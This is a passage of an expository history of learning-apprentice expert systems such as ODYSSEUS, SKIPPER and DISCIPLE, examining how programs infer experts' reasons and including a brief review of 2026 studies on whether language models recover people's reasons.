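Suppose the designer chose her three NOR gates for speed, but the program's theory explains the choice by transistor count. The explanation is valid in that the circuit does use fewer transistors, and that could have been a good reason to choose it.

With the second determination above, PED would learn to prefer fewer transistors. On the next module it would recommend the 15-transistor design, and the designer would override it with the faster 17-transistor one. Her two choices contradict the determination, because she preferred the design with fewer transistors the first time and rejected it the second. A program that checked for such contradictions could detect that its theory was missing a reason, but it could not identify the reason.

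A program can learn less from one action when its theory allows for more reasons. A more careful theory would include the rule that transistor count, delay and library cells together determine the preference. The designer's circuit was better than its rival on all three measures, so with this rule the program could conclude only that she prefers a design that is better on all three. Leaving ties aside, it would need at least three more examples, each with a different measure favoring the opposite design from the other two.

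ASK's advantage is that the reason comes from the person who made the choice. If the program has a feature for delay, the designer can click on it. But ASK checks only that the justifications distinguish the preferred action from the rejected one. Fewer transistors, less delay and the use of library cells would each pass that test for the three NOR gates.

ASK also starts the list with the program's own reasons, and in the sample dialogue the doctor left them all in. This is risky because the finished rule requires every item on the list. If the designer added speed and left in a true statement about transistors, the rule would favour circuits that were both small and fast, but on the second module the smallest of the three designs is not the fastest. It would be better to ask the designer whether she would still choose the NOR gates if they were slower than the alternative. ASK did present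 hypothetical cases, but it used them to set the range of a reason the user had already given, not to find out whether the choice depended on that reason.

Some reasons can't go on the list. Gruber tried to reproduce the strategy of NEOMYCIN, another program for medical diagnosis. One of NEOMYCIN's rules was to follow up a suspected disease by considering its more specific forms. MUM's medical knowledge wasn't organized from general diseases to specific ones, so ASK could not acquire the rule until somebody reorganized it.

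The expert may also be mistaken about her own reasons. Gruber acknowledged that experienced people can lose awareness of the steps they once reasoned through. He also cited a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which argued that people explaining their decisions afterwards often give a plausible theory instead of what actually influenced them. He replied that ASK requires experts only to justify their behaviour, not to describe their thinking. The strategy a medical professor teaches can be sound even if she practises another. This is a good defence of ASK as a way to build a competent adviser, but it means giving up on finding out why the expert made the choice.

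Gruber's attempt to model cancer treatment shows that the difference can matter. ONCOCIN, a program for managing chemotherapy, followed protocols, which are fixed treatment plans that researchers are testing. The justification for giving a drug was often just that it belonged to a combination called VAM, and that VAM came next in protocol 20-83-1. There was also a medical reason to give VAM, which can help prevent small-cell lung tumours from becoming resistant. An apprentice with a good theory of chemotherapy would have found the medical reason and learned to recommend VAM for other patients with the same cancer. But the doctor chose VAM because the protocol called for it, and she might have given something else to a patient on a different protocol.

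### Can language models recover people's reasons?

A large language model can produce a plausible reason for most choices without a hand-written domain theory or any determinations, but that reason may not be the person's own. Some studies from 2026 address this question.

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) used a survey in which 94 women in India rated how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens and explained why. The researchers coded the explanations under seven headings, such as price, trust in the claims, and texture, and marked whether each factor counted for or against buying. These reasons substantially improved predictions of the ratings. The researchers then had language models predict the reasons from information about the respondent and the product, without her rating or explanation. The predicted reasons often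 sounded plausible but frequently repeated the product description and missed why the respondent had accepted or rejected the product.

The study is small, and its authors work for a company, Kairosity. Language models also coded the women's explanations. The task was harder than an apprentice's in one respect, because LEAP and ASK could see what the expert had chosen. The women wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so the explanations may not give the real causes of the ratings either.

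*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, had people and language models judge which of two replies was better. When both preferred the same reply, the themes in their reasons matched in 68 per cent of cases. That is considerable overlap, although the figure also counts themes that neither side mentioned. The people and the models were each explaining their own choices. Neither study asked a model to explain a person's recorded choice and then compared its explanation with the person's.

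According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning that led to correct predictions of people's choices between risky options. The trained model referred more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases, which could suggest hypotheses for later experiments. But a model can predict a choice correctly without following the person's reasoning. For example, it might predict a designer's choice because that choice saves transistors, when the designer actually wanted speed.

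Wang (2026) makes this objection in general form in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*. A system that predicts a choice and attaches a persuasive story could pass most current tests, so passing them doesn't show that a model has explained the choice. Wang wants researchers to specify what they claim to have explained, such as a preference or a rule of thumb, and then look for evidence that rules out weaker accounts. For a rule of thumb, this means observing what people do in cases, such as the designer's second module, where the rule and its closest rivals lead to different choices.

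## How did ODYSSEUS learn from a doctor's questions it could not explain?

David Wilkins designed ODYSSEUS, a learning apprentice for medical diagnosis, to learn from actions it could not explain. LEAP, by contrast, learned nothing from a circuit it could not prove correct. When ODYSSEUS could not explain why a doctor asked a patient a question, it treated this as a sign that the doctor knew a medical fact it lacked, and tried to work out that fact. When it could explain the question, it had nothing to learn because it already had the knowledge behind the question.

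An explanation can also fail because the program has the wrong idea of how doctors go about a diagnosis. But ODYSSEUS treated its account of diagnostic strategy as complete and correct, and changed only its medical knowledge. Wilkins's 1987 thesis, *Apprenticeship learning techniques for knowledge-based systems*, describes its main achievement as showing that a program with an explicit strategy for a general kind of problem, such as diagnosis, can use that strategy to learn the facts of a particular field.

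### A strategy with no medicine in it

ODYSSEUS could treat strategy and medicine differently because NEOMYCIN, the diagnostic program whose knowledge it refined, stored them separately, whereas MYCIN had mixed them. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) recalled running into this problem with GUIDON, which taught students from MYCIN's rules. In one session, a student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* was causing a patient's infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though one of MYCIN's rules linked *Neisseria* to patients aged between 15 and 55. The rule had not fired because MYCIN had not yet settled its other conditions, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that mattered.

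Age has a different role in another of MYCIN's rules, which is roughly that if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, *Diplococcus* may be the cause. The medical link is between alcoholism and *Diplococcus*. The age condition only stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. It is strategy, but it is written in the same form as the medical fact.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also a poor guide to strategy. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about alcoholism, then about a hospital-acquired infection, a throat condition and an ear infection, and then about removal of the spleen. The first and last questions concern one organism, and the three in between concern another. MYCIN jumped back and forth because it tried its rules in the order people had entered them. Doctors tend to group such questions, so a program meant to follow a doctor's reasoning needs to explain why the doctor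 asks each question at that point.

Clancey drew on the teaching of Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford for explaining how to think about a case. In 1980, Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger began to record interviews and classes with him. Beckett's advice contained hardly any medical terms. He told students to ask a few general questions before "zeroing in", to avoid leaving out important possibilities at the top, and to consider both common causes and serious ones that might be rare. Clancey's group turned this advice into a program.

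NEOMYCIN's medical facts include a classification of diseases, from general to specific, and relations such as which diseases can cause double vision and which questions follow up a headache. Its diagnostic procedure consists of strategy metarules, which are rules about how to conduct a diagnosis, stated separately from the medical facts. One is roughly "Given a hypothesis, consider its common causes." The metarules refer to diseases and symptoms only through variables, and NEOMYCIN looks up the particular ones when it applies a metarule to a patient. Together, the metarules control every question and inference. Davis had already used metarules in TEIRESIAS, but his contained medical terms as well as strategy.

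A diagnosis in NEOMYCIN usually starts in the middle of the disease classification, at a disease suggested by the patient's first complaints. The program then looks upwards to check whether a quite different kind of disease could be responsible, and downwards to find the specific type. It goes down only as far as the treatment requires. For example, it does not try to identify the type of a viral meningitis, because doctors treat all the types the same way, "with a lot of aspirin and orange juice".

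Removing the medical facts from NEOMYCIN left HERACLES, a reusable shell that still contained the diagnostic procedure. MINERVA was a later shell of this kind. An apprentice that can interpret the metarules can in principle learn the facts for any field in which people diagnose problems this way.

ODYSSEUS depended on a doctor behaving as the metarules would predict. Clancey did not claim that doctors reason through these general statements each time, or even that they realize the patterns exist. The metarules came mostly from one articulate teacher, Beckett. Clancey's group checked them against the reasoning of Beckett's best student, who clearly followed the procedure Beckett taught, but Clancey accepted that other students might not find it useful.

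### Reading a question like a sentence

Clancey compared the metarules to a grammar. A program can use them to work out the role of each question in a diagnosis, as a reader uses grammar to work out the role of each word in a sentence. An explanation in ODYSSEUS is a proof that links the doctor's question to a diagnostic goal through metarules and medical facts. For example, the doctor asked about double vision because he was testing for a brain tumour, and double vision is evidence for one.

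ODYSSEUS's proof shows only that a question had a purpose under NEOMYCIN's strategy, not that it was a good question, whereas LEAP's proof shows that a circuit was correct. ODYSSEUS's proof is therefore closer to an explanation of why the expert acted, but that explanation may be wrong, because one question can serve several goals. A doctor may ask about fever as a routine opening question, to test for meningitis, or to tell an infection from an injury.

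ODYSSEUS started from the question and searched for every chain that led from it to a goal. A 1985 report on the program gave an average of ten competing explanations per action and a maximum of about a hundred. A computer can list that many, but a program that picked one at random would usually be wrong.

Clancey's group tested these interpretations on "synthetic" students. They altered NEOMYCIN's knowledge in known ways, let the altered program ask the questions, and compared ODYSSEUS's interpretation with the changes they had made. This let them check whether the interpretation was correct, which is impossible with a human doctor. The group also had teaching in mind, because the method that finds what knowledge a program lacks by watching a doctor can also find what a student lacks by watching the student.

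When the expert was human, ODYSSEUS narrowed the choice by requiring the doctor to state the hypothesis he was pursuing with each question. This was less than ASK required of its users, who had to pick out the reasons for their choices, but it still added to the doctor's normal work. Donoho and Wilkins, in *Exploiting the Ordering of Observed Problem-solving Steps for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1994), criticized ODYSSEUS for making the expert articulate his strategy instead of just solving the problem.

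### One missing fact in a headache case

A simplified headache case, made up for illustration, shows how ODYSSEUS turned an unexplained question into a new fact. A woman complains of a headache. The doctor asks how long she has had it, and says he is considering a tension headache. ODYSSEUS has a metarule to follow up a new symptom with questions that clarify it, and a fact that duration is a follow-up question for headache. Together they fully explain the doctor's question, so ODYSSEUS moves on.

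A few questions later, the doctor asks whether bright light hurts her eyes. He says he now has migraine in mind.

1. **Detecting the gap.** One metarule is to test a hypothesis by asking about a symptom that is evidence for it. To explain the doctor's question with this metarule, ODYSSEUS needs a fact that connects sensitivity to light with migraine. The program has a fact connecting it with meningitis, but none connecting it with migraine. The other metarules don't lead from the question to the doctor's hypothesis either, so the explanation fails.
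2. **Conjecturing a fact.** ODYSSEUS keeps the metarule fixed and looks for a single medical fact that would complete the chain. Here the fact is that sensitivity to light is evidence for migraine. Another metarule may suggest a different candidate, such as that sensitivity to light is a follow-up question for headache.
3. **Testing the fact.** ODYSSEUS applies a confirmation procedure, a test of whether a conjectured fact is acceptable. For a claim about evidence, it can check a library of solved cases to see whether sensitivity to light is more common in patients with migraine than in others. If the fact passes, ODYSSEUS adds it to the medical knowledge.

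The doctor never has to state the fact or estimate its strength. Because NEOMYCIN stores the fact separately from any particular use, other metarules can use it too. The program learned it from a question that tested for migraine, but if a later patient mentions that light hurts her eyes, another metarule can use the same fact to add migraine as a new hypothesis.

ODYSSEUS looks for only one missing fact, which keeps the search manageable. If it allowed two, it could connect almost any question to almost any disease through some intermediate condition. However, this limit means ODYSSEUS cannot learn from a question that depends on two facts it lacks, which is more likely when the knowledge base is very incomplete.

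The assumption about strategy carries more risk. Suppose the doctor asks whether the woman is pregnant, because that affects which drug he can prescribe. The hypothesis in focus is still migraine, but the question has nothing to do with diagnosis. A program whose only strategy is diagnostic will look for a medical fact to explain the question, most naturally that pregnancy is evidence for migraine. The case library might support this, because migraine is more common in women of childbearing age, so pregnancy could be more frequent among the migraine patients than among the others. The program would then add a statistical association that was not the doctor's reason for asking, and the confirmation procedure would not detect the mistake.

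ODYSSEUS's explanations also leave out part of what a doctor might answer when asked "Why?" Clancey illustrated this with MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under seven. A doctor could justify the decision by stating the rule, by saying that age is one of several factors that can rule out a drug, or by describing when in the process he considers such factors. He could also explain that the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and discolours them, a kind of answer Clancey called support. A doctor who knows the support can judge when to break the rule, for instance when tetracycline is the only drug available and the child might die without it. NEOMYCIN concentrated on strategy and on how medical knowledge is organized, so ODYSSEUS could learn that one thing was evidence for another without learning why.

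### Good rules that do harm together

The confirmation step needs a way to measure how good a rule is. *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (Wilkins and Ma, 1989) shows how to calculate a rule's strength from a case library. Its example is a rule that a patient who has had surgery and has a gram-negative infection probably has *Klebsiella*, a type of bacterium. The library had 104 cases, 23 of them with *Klebsiella*. The rule's conditions held in 10 of those 23 and in 8 of the other 81. These proportions gave the rule a certainty of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

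Narrowing "surgery" to "neurosurgery" reduces the false matches from eight to two and raises the certainty to 0.92, but the narrower rule identifies only about six of the *Klebsiella* patients instead of ten. Its errors are also harder for other rules to outweigh, because the rule is stronger. Wilkins and Ma argued that people should expect a probabilistic rule to fail sometimes, and should not rewrite it every time it does.

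The part of ODYSSEUS that induced rules from cases accepted a rule only if it covered enough cases, distinguished well enough between diseases, was reasonably simple, and was not too similar to the other rules in the cases it picked out. Wilkins and Ma found that raising such standards did not always produce a better set of rules. They called a knowledge base sociopathic if every item is good individually but removing some would improve the program's performance, however much computing time it had. By their account, almost all knowledge bases with probabilistic rules are sociopathic.

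Suppose, for example, that a program adds up the evidence for a disease and diagnoses it if the total is above zero. A healthy patient matches two rules worth +0.3 each and one worth −0.4, so the total is +0.2 and the program wrongly diagnoses the disease. Deleting one of the positive rules lowers the total to −0.1, which corrects the diagnosis. The deleted rule may still have been a good guide for most patients who matched it, but combined with the other positive rule, it gave too much weight to the disease.

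Wilkins and Ma had first tried to fix such problems as TEIRESIAS did, by correcting one wrong case at a time, but a correction often made other cases go wrong, and the process seldom settled on an acceptable set of rules. They could not adjust the certainties by hand either, because these came from the library's statistics, so the remaining option was to delete rules. Even a set of 20 rules has more than a million possible subsets, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such problem, so they used an approximate method.

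Each fact that ODYSSEUS learned could be medically sensible and pass its test, and the program could still get worse at diagnosis. Any apprentice that confirms one fact at a time has this problem, so the knowledge base has to be judged as a whole, by how many patients it diagnoses correctly.

### 112 patients and two watched cases

Wilkins reported such a test in 1990, on 112 cases. The starting knowledge base diagnosed 32 correctly, or 29 per cent. Repairing incorrect rules raised this to 62, or 55 per cent. After ODYSSEUS added facts learned from a doctor's work on two cases, the program diagnosed 73 correctly, or 65 per cent. Case-based learning, which used solved cases instead of a doctor's individual questions, diagnosed 68 correctly.

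The total improvement was 41 more correct diagnoses. Of these, 30 came from correcting what the program already had, before ODYSSEUS had watched anyone, and 11 came from watching a doctor work on two cases. That is a good result for so little of a doctor's time, considering how long knowledge engineers took to get rules by interview.

The lead over case-based learning is less convincing, because it amounts to five patients out of 112 and comes from watching a doctor handle two cases. A different doctor, or the same doctor with other patients, would have asked other questions and exposed other gaps, so the result could easily have been higher or lower.

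The doctor misdiagnosed one of the two cases. A program that learns from cases labelled with the correct disease would have had the wrong label for half of them. The error matters less for ODYSSEUS because it learns from the doctor's questions. Asking about sensitivity to light is a reasonable way to test for migraine even if the doctor later reaches the wrong conclusion. But some of his questions may have contributed to the misdiagnosis, and in that case only the confirmation procedure could have kept his mistake out of the knowledge base.

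How well the result of 73 would hold for new patients also depends on where the confirming cases came from. If the library shared patients with the test set, ODYSSEUS would have accepted facts partly because they fitted the patients on whom Wilkins later tested it, and the 73 would be too optimistic. The statistics in Wilkins and Ma's example come from 104 cases and the 1990 test used 112, but this difference does not rule out an overlap, since one patient could belong to both sets. An overlap would affect the comparison with case-based learning less if both methods drew on the same library.

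The diagnoses also can't show whether ODYSSEUS found the facts the doctor had in mind. A fact he never considered could improve the score, and one he relied on could fail the statistical test because the library had too few relevant patients.

If ODYSSEUS had performed badly, it would have been hard to tell whether its account of strategy was wrong or the idea of learning from unexplained questions was flawed. Donoho and Wilkins saw this as a weakness of the earlier work and designed a new experiment to separate the two possible causes.

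### Guessing the focus from the order of the questions

SKIPPER, a program by Donoho and Wilkins, tried to infer what the expert was considering from the questions he had already asked and the answers he had received, rather than requiring him to state a hypothesis. They tested it on audiology, the diagnosis of hearing problems.

In their example, the program being corrected has four rules, which in simplified form are:

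- **Rule 1:** over 60, a history of noise exposure, and a type A result on a tympanogram (a test of the eardrum) indicate hearing loss from age and noise.
- **Rule 2:** 60 or under, with mild loss in an air-conduction hearing test, indicates an unknown cause.
- **Rule 3:** over 60, very poor speech recognition, and no history of nausea indicate loss from age with possible Ménière's disease, a disorder of the inner ear.
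- **Rule 4:** over 60, no history of dizziness, and a type A tympanogram indicate loss from age.

The expert finds out that the patient is over 60 and has no history of nausea or noise exposure. He then asks for the air-conduction test, which is normal, and the tympanogram, which is type A. He diagnoses hearing loss from age.

SKIPPER's weaker assumption is that the expert never asks an irrelevant question. Asking about nausea is relevant because of rule 3, and asking about noise because of rule 1. But the air-conduction test appears only in rule 2, which the patient's age has already excluded. The request for the test is therefore unexplained, so the expert must know something that the four rules leave out. The program detects this gap only because the expert asked for the test after learning the patient's age.

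A stronger assumption is that the expert tests one hypothesis at a time. Nausea appears only in rule 3, so an expert who asks about nausea should ask about speech next. This expert asks about noise instead, so the question about nausea also becomes unexplained. Stronger assumptions expose more gaps, but they also lead the program to find gaps that don't exist whenever a real expert is less orderly than assumed. With no assumptions, the program could explain every question as random.

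SKIPPER used both assumptions. To infer the focus, it discarded every case in its library that did not match the answers so far and considered the diagnoses of the rest. In the example, the two remaining candidates were age-related hearing loss alone and age-related hearing loss with possible Ménière's disease.

It then built a new rule around the unexplained test. One starting point was "mild loss in the air-conduction test indicates loss from age", which was correct for 28 of the 76 training cases that matched it, or 36.8 per cent. SKIPPER tried adding each of the earlier answers as a condition. Requiring the patient to be over 60 raised the accuracy to 65.9 per cent, more than either of the other answers. Adding "no history of noise exposure" raised it to 92.6 per cent. Adding "no history of nausea" as well lowered it slightly, to 92.3 per cent, so SKIPPER left that condition out.

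The finished rule requires mild loss, but the patient whose case prompted it had a normal result, so the rule would not have helped with that patient. The expert's behaviour showed only that the air-conduction test mattered at that point, and the rest of the rule came from the library. LEAP could take the relevant conditions from its proof, but SKIPPER had no proof and had to search for them. Donoho and Wilkins acknowledged that the order of the questions gave little help with this search. The most useful condition might come from the question just before the unexplained one or from the first question.

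### An expert made of rules

The experiments used a standard collection of 226 audiology cases with 24 diagnoses. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, produced a starting set of rules from some of the cases, and SKIPPER refined them using the same cases. It then deleted rules that did not help on those cases, a simple guard against the harmful combinations that Wilkins and Ma had described. Donoho and Wilkins measured accuracy on the remaining cases. They repeated the procedure ten times for each size of training set and reported 99 per cent confidence intervals for the gains.

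| Training cases | C4.5 rules (% correct) | After SKIPPER (% correct) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 17.6 ± 9.2 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 44.1 | 18.5 ± 15.6 |
| 25 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 7.7 ± 8.4 |
| 50 | 59.6 | 71.7 | 12.1 ± 8.3 |
| 75 | 67.3 | 77.2 | 9.9 ± 2.6 |
| 100 | 67.9 | 82.1 | 14.2 ± 8.4 |
| 125 | 72.3 | 82.3 | 10.0 ± 4.8 |
| 150 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 10.4 ± 5.5 |

Accuracy rose at every size, although with 25 cases the range for the gain includes zero. SKIPPER's rules did slightly better with 75 cases than C4.5's did with 150.

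The "expert", however, was another set of rules, not a person. C4.5 had produced these rules from all 226 cases, and Donoho and Wilkins recorded the order in which they would request information. This guaranteed that the expert followed the strategy SKIPPER assumed, so an expert who reasoned differently could not have caused a failure. SKIPPER's success supports the idea that a program can learn from unexplained questions, provided its account of the expert's strategy is right.

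The arrangement also gave SKIPPER help that a real audiologist could not. The expert's rules came partly from the cases used to measure accuracy, so its choice of questions could reflect patterns in the patients SKIPPER was later tested on. A human expert would also know many things that the training cases don't show, but would not normally have learned them from the test patients.

Donoho and Wilkins compared SKIPPER only with the C4.5 rules it started from. SKIPPER had the expert's questions, but it also searched the same data again for rules and pruned the result. Comparing it with a version that chose tests at random, then searched and pruned in the same way, would have shown how much of the gain came from watching the expert.

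Donoho and Wilkins left the richer strategies of NEOMYCIN and ODYSSEUS for later work. A doctor following NEOMYCIN's strategy may ask a general question with no particular disease in mind, or set aside one hypothesis to rule out a more serious one. SKIPPER would have treated some of these questions as signs of missing medical knowledge, even though the doctor was only being thorough.

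## How did DISCIPLE learn from an expert when its theory was weak?

DISCIPLE checked its guesses with the expert, whereas ODYSSEUS and SKIPPER guessed at the knowledge behind an unexplained question and checked the guess against a library of old cases. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987) presented the first prototype in *DISCIPLE-1* and used it to design manufacturing processes for loudspeakers. Gheorghe Tecuci, then a researcher in Bucharest, developed the program further in a thesis for the University of Paris-South and kept building new versions after he moved to the United States in 1990.

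### No proof that the glue will hold

A made-up example from loudspeaker assembly shows why Kodratoff and Tecuci stopped requiring proof. An engineer attaches a paper cone to a steel frame by spreading a certain glue on the cone's rim and pressing the cone onto the frame. To prove that this works, as LEAP proved its circuits, a program would need a theory of how the glue soaks into paper, how it cures against steel, and how hard the cone will shake at full volume. A factory has no such theory, and the engineer manages without one because she knows that the glue sticks to paper and to steel.

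A program can store such facts in a network of concepts that links the glue to the materials it sticks to, and each material to its broader class. These facts are reasonable candidates for the engineer's reason, though they don't prove that the joint will hold, since a glue that sticks to both parts may still be too brittle. The engineer can confirm or reject them. Kodratoff and Tecuci proposed using the incomplete theory to ask the user "clever questions" and getting the missing knowledge from the answers.

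An explanation in DISCIPLE is a set of connected facts that the program treats as true and the expert accepts as relevant. It is therefore much weaker than a proof.

A theory may also be strong in some places and weak in others. Tecuci and Kodratoff (1989) designed DISCIPLE to handle this case in *Multi-Strategy Learning in Nonhomongeneous Domain Theories*. If DISCIPLE had a complete theory of an example, it used explanation-based learning, much as in the stacking problem. If the theory was weak, it combined explanations with analogy and comparison of examples. If a program's theory contains nothing that links the objects in an example, the program has no explanation to propose and no basis for an analogy, so it can only compare cases unless the expert supplies the links.

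In his introduction to *Multistrategy Learning*, a 1993 special issue of *Informatica*, Tecuci argued for mixing methods because in many real situations the learner has too little knowledge for explanation-based learning and too few examples for induction.

### Learning to repair a satellite

*Building an Adaptive Agent to Monitor and Repair the Electrical Power System*, by Tecuci, Hieb and Dybala, works through the method in detail with a later version, DISCIPLE-OPS. By then Tecuci's group had applied successive versions to loudspeakers, inorganic chemistry, robot planning, geography questions and simulated military commanders. DISCIPLE-OPS was meant to act as a ground station, monitoring a satellite's power supply and sending repair commands to the satellite under a human operator who could correct it. It was trained on a simplified NASA simulator with two solar arrays, a battery, six switches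 and several meters.

The program's theory of this system was weak because it had no account of how electricity behaves. Its network contained the type of each part (switch1 is a solar-array switch, which is a kind of switch), the connections between parts, and descriptions of the system's correct states by day and by night.

1. **The expert solves a problem.** A fault occurs that none of the program's rules covers, and the operator orders "cycle switch1". DISCIPLE-OPS asks which observations led to this. He answers that ammeter1 reads low, that it is daytime, and that switch1 is open.
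2. **The program proposes explanations.** It searches the network for facts that involve these parts and offers them piece by piece. Is it relevant that switch1 is open and connects to ammeter1, which reads low? The operator answers yes. Is it relevant that ammeter1 reads low and connects to node1? No. Is it relevant that solar-array1 connects to switch1, which is open? Yes.
3. **The program forms a rule with two conditions.** The cautious condition, called the plausible lower bound, restates the accepted facts and fits only this one fault. The bold condition, the plausible upper bound, keeps the connections between the parts but turns every part into "something" and every value into a variable.
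4. **The program tries an analogy.** In a new fault, ammeter2 reads low by day, and an open switch2 stands between it and solar-array2. Only the upper bound fits, so DISCIPLE-OPS proposes cycling switch2 and waits for a verdict. The operator accepts. The program widens the lower bound just enough to take in both faults, so that it now covers any ammeter, any solar-array switch and any solar array.
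5. **The operator rejects an analogy.** The next fault looks like the first one, except that switch1 is closed. The upper bound allows any position, so the program proposes cycling switch1, and the operator refuses. DISCIPLE-OPS displays the two faults side by side and asks which differences matter. He picks the position of the switch, and the program narrows the upper bound to open switches. He also gives the right repair, which is to reset solar-array1, and the program starts a second rule from that.

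The first rule changed as follows:

| Part of the condition | Lower bound at first | Upper bound at first | Lower bound after both cases | Upper bound after both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | ammeter1, reading low | Anything with a reading | Any ammeter reading low | Anything with a reading |
| Time | clock1, day | Anything with a time | clock1, day | Anything with a time |
| Switch | switch1, open, connected to the meter | Anything connected to the meter, in any position | Any solar-array switch, open, connected to the meter | Anything connected to the meter, in the open position |
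| Power source | solar-array1, connected to the switch | Anything connected to the switch | Any solar array connected to the switch | Anything connected to the switch |

Such a pair of bounds is a plausible version space. Let *C* be all the situations in which the action really is right, *L* those that fit the lower bound, and *U* those that fit the upper bound. The intention is that

*L* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *U*,

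meaning that the lower bound covers only right cases and the upper bound covers all of them. If a situation falls in *L*, the program acts on its own, and the satellite paper calls the result a routine repair. If it falls in *U* but outside *L*, the program makes a proposal, an "innovative" repair. If it falls outside *U*, the rule does not apply. If no rule applies, the operator has to provide a "creative" repair, from which the program learns a new rule. Each yes enlarges *L* and each no shrinks *U*, in both cases by as little as possible. If the two ever meet, the program has an exact rule.

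The two bounds may never meet. Tecuci and colleagues call them plausible because the program built them from an explanation that may be incomplete and then generalized it without proof. The network may also lack the concepts that the exact condition requires. The lower bound can then include cases where the action is wrong, and the upper bound can exclude cases where it is right. Tecuci and colleagues didn't regard this as a weakness, because the program can use a half-learned rule and keep improving it. That defence is fair for the upper bound, which triggers only proposals while an expert is watching, but less convincing for the lower bound, on which the program acts without asking.

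### Making the rule too broad on purpose

DISCIPLE deliberately generalized beyond what its explanation supported, whereas LEAP generalized only as far as its proof allowed. Kodratoff and Tecuci claimed that over-generalization is harmless when a program interacts with a user, and that it is "useful and necessary".

The argument for "necessary" is strong. Had DISCIPLE-OPS kept only the lower bound, it would have had a rule about switch1 and nothing to suggest when switch2 failed. It could have waited for the operator to repair every switch, but then it would have been storing cases. To ask a question whose answer it doesn't know, a program needs a guess that goes beyond its knowledge, and the upper bound supplies these guesses. Even the wrong guess in the example was useful, because the program learned from the refusal that the position of the switch mattered, which led to a new rule about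 resetting the array.

The program's questions were not necessarily clever. In the first exchange, the operator had already named the open switch as one of the observations behind his repair. The program put that observation into the lower bound but removed it from the upper bound, along with the low reading and the time of day, so it later had to ask about the switch again. After the refusal, the upper bound still accepted any reading and any hour. The program could therefore still propose cycling an open switch during a fault at night, or when the meter read normally, and the operator would have to judge those proposals too.

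Some repetition is justified, because a person who lists what he saw has not said that each item was necessary. The refusal established that the open position was necessary. But a better first guess would have saved some of the questions, as Tecuci and colleagues acknowledged. DISCIPLE-OPS built its upper bounds the same way in every field, by turning everything except the connections into variables. Tecuci and colleagues wanted to replace this procedure with a method suited to power systems.

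A wrong proposal is harmless only if someone checks it first. Tecuci and colleagues planned for the program to work alone after its training and to keep making innovative repairs. If a repair succeeded, the program would widen the lower bound. If it failed, the program would narrow the upper bound, but only after it had sent the wrong command. That does no harm on a simulator, but on a satellite an over-general rule could do damage before anyone could reject the command.

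### How many questions must the expert answer?

In the satellite dialogue, the operator answers eight questions from the program after giving his first repair. The program asks once for his observations, offers an explanation three times, asks twice for a verdict on a new case, and then asks once what the difference was and once for the right repair. It then has a useful but inexact rule and the beginning of a second, for which the operator will again have to confirm explanations and judge analogies. The paper gives this worked example rather than a trial, so it has no figures for how many questions a whole set of rules would take.

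Explanations reduce the number of conditions the program has to consider. In an invented example, suppose a rule involves three objects, and the program could describe each at any of four levels, such as "switch1", "solar-array switch", "switch" and "something". There are 4³ = 64 possible conditions, so the program could find the right one with six questions if each eliminated half of those remaining. Without an explanation, the program might have to consider ten objects from the scene instead of three. There would then be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible conditions, and the program would need 20 such questions. Kodratoff and Tecuci listed this narrowing as one of two uses of an explanation. The other was to generate new examples analogous to the first.

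Real questions would be less efficient than that, since a suitable case may not be available. DISCIPLE-OPS learned from whatever faults the simulator produced, and it would have learned little about a given rule from many of them.

The plausible version space also simplified Tom Mitchell's earlier version spaces, in which a program keeps all the most specific and most general conditions that fit the examples so far. The number of these conditions can grow very large, because each rejected case may allow many ways to narrow a condition. DISCIPLE keeps one bound of each kind and prompts the expert to say how to narrow it. Tecuci and colleagues claimed that their method therefore needs significantly fewer examples. However, a wrong answer from the expert can exclude the right condition. For example, if the operator rejects a proposal made at night with a normal reading, and both features differ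 from the accepted cases, the program relies on his answer about which one mattered.

De Raedt and Bruynooghe's *Towards Friendly Concept-Learners* describes CLINT, a program of the same period intended as a component for learning apprentices. Its questions are simpler than DISCIPLE's, because it asks the user only whether particular examples are correct, never why. In the paper's demonstration, the user teaches CLINT what it means for two objects to have the same colour, starting with a table and a block that match. CLINT at first considers only what kind of thing each object is. It asks about two more pairs, is told that both match, and concludes that any two objects have the same colour. The user then points out a table and a block that don't match. CLINT withdraws its rule and starts to consider properties such as weight and colour, then also relations between those properties. After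 five more questions about pairs, it arrives at the right definition.

Altogether CLINT asked nine questions, two of them to check that a table and a block are objects. A user who could have answered "because they are the same colour" would have needed only one question. The comparison is slightly unfair to CLINT, because a user can teach it by recognizing correct examples without being able to say what makes them correct. With DISCIPLE, the expert needs less patience but more insight. Tecuci and colleagues listed reducing the expert's "burden of explanation" as future work, and later tests with military experts showed how well people coped with it.

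### When the network lacks the right concept

In the loudspeaker example, the program may lack the vocabulary to express the expert's reason. From the cone and the frame, it has learned that one can attach part *x* to part *y* by spreading glue *z* on *x* and pressing the parts together, provided *z* sticks to both. It now proposes to glue the voice coil, the copper winding that drives the cone, to the cardboard tube that carries it, since the glue sticks to copper and cardboard. The engineer refuses because the coil gets hot in use and this glue softens with heat. The program's network contains materials and what sticks to them, but nothing about temperature.

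When the program asks for the relevant difference, the engineer can't select the real one because the network doesn't contain it. She can instead point to a difference that the network does contain, for instance that the coil is copper and the cone is paper. The program then narrows its rule's upper bound to exclude copper, a condition she approved even though it was never her reason. It will make no more mistakes with voice coils, but it will also stop proposing the glue for a copper terminal that stays cool.

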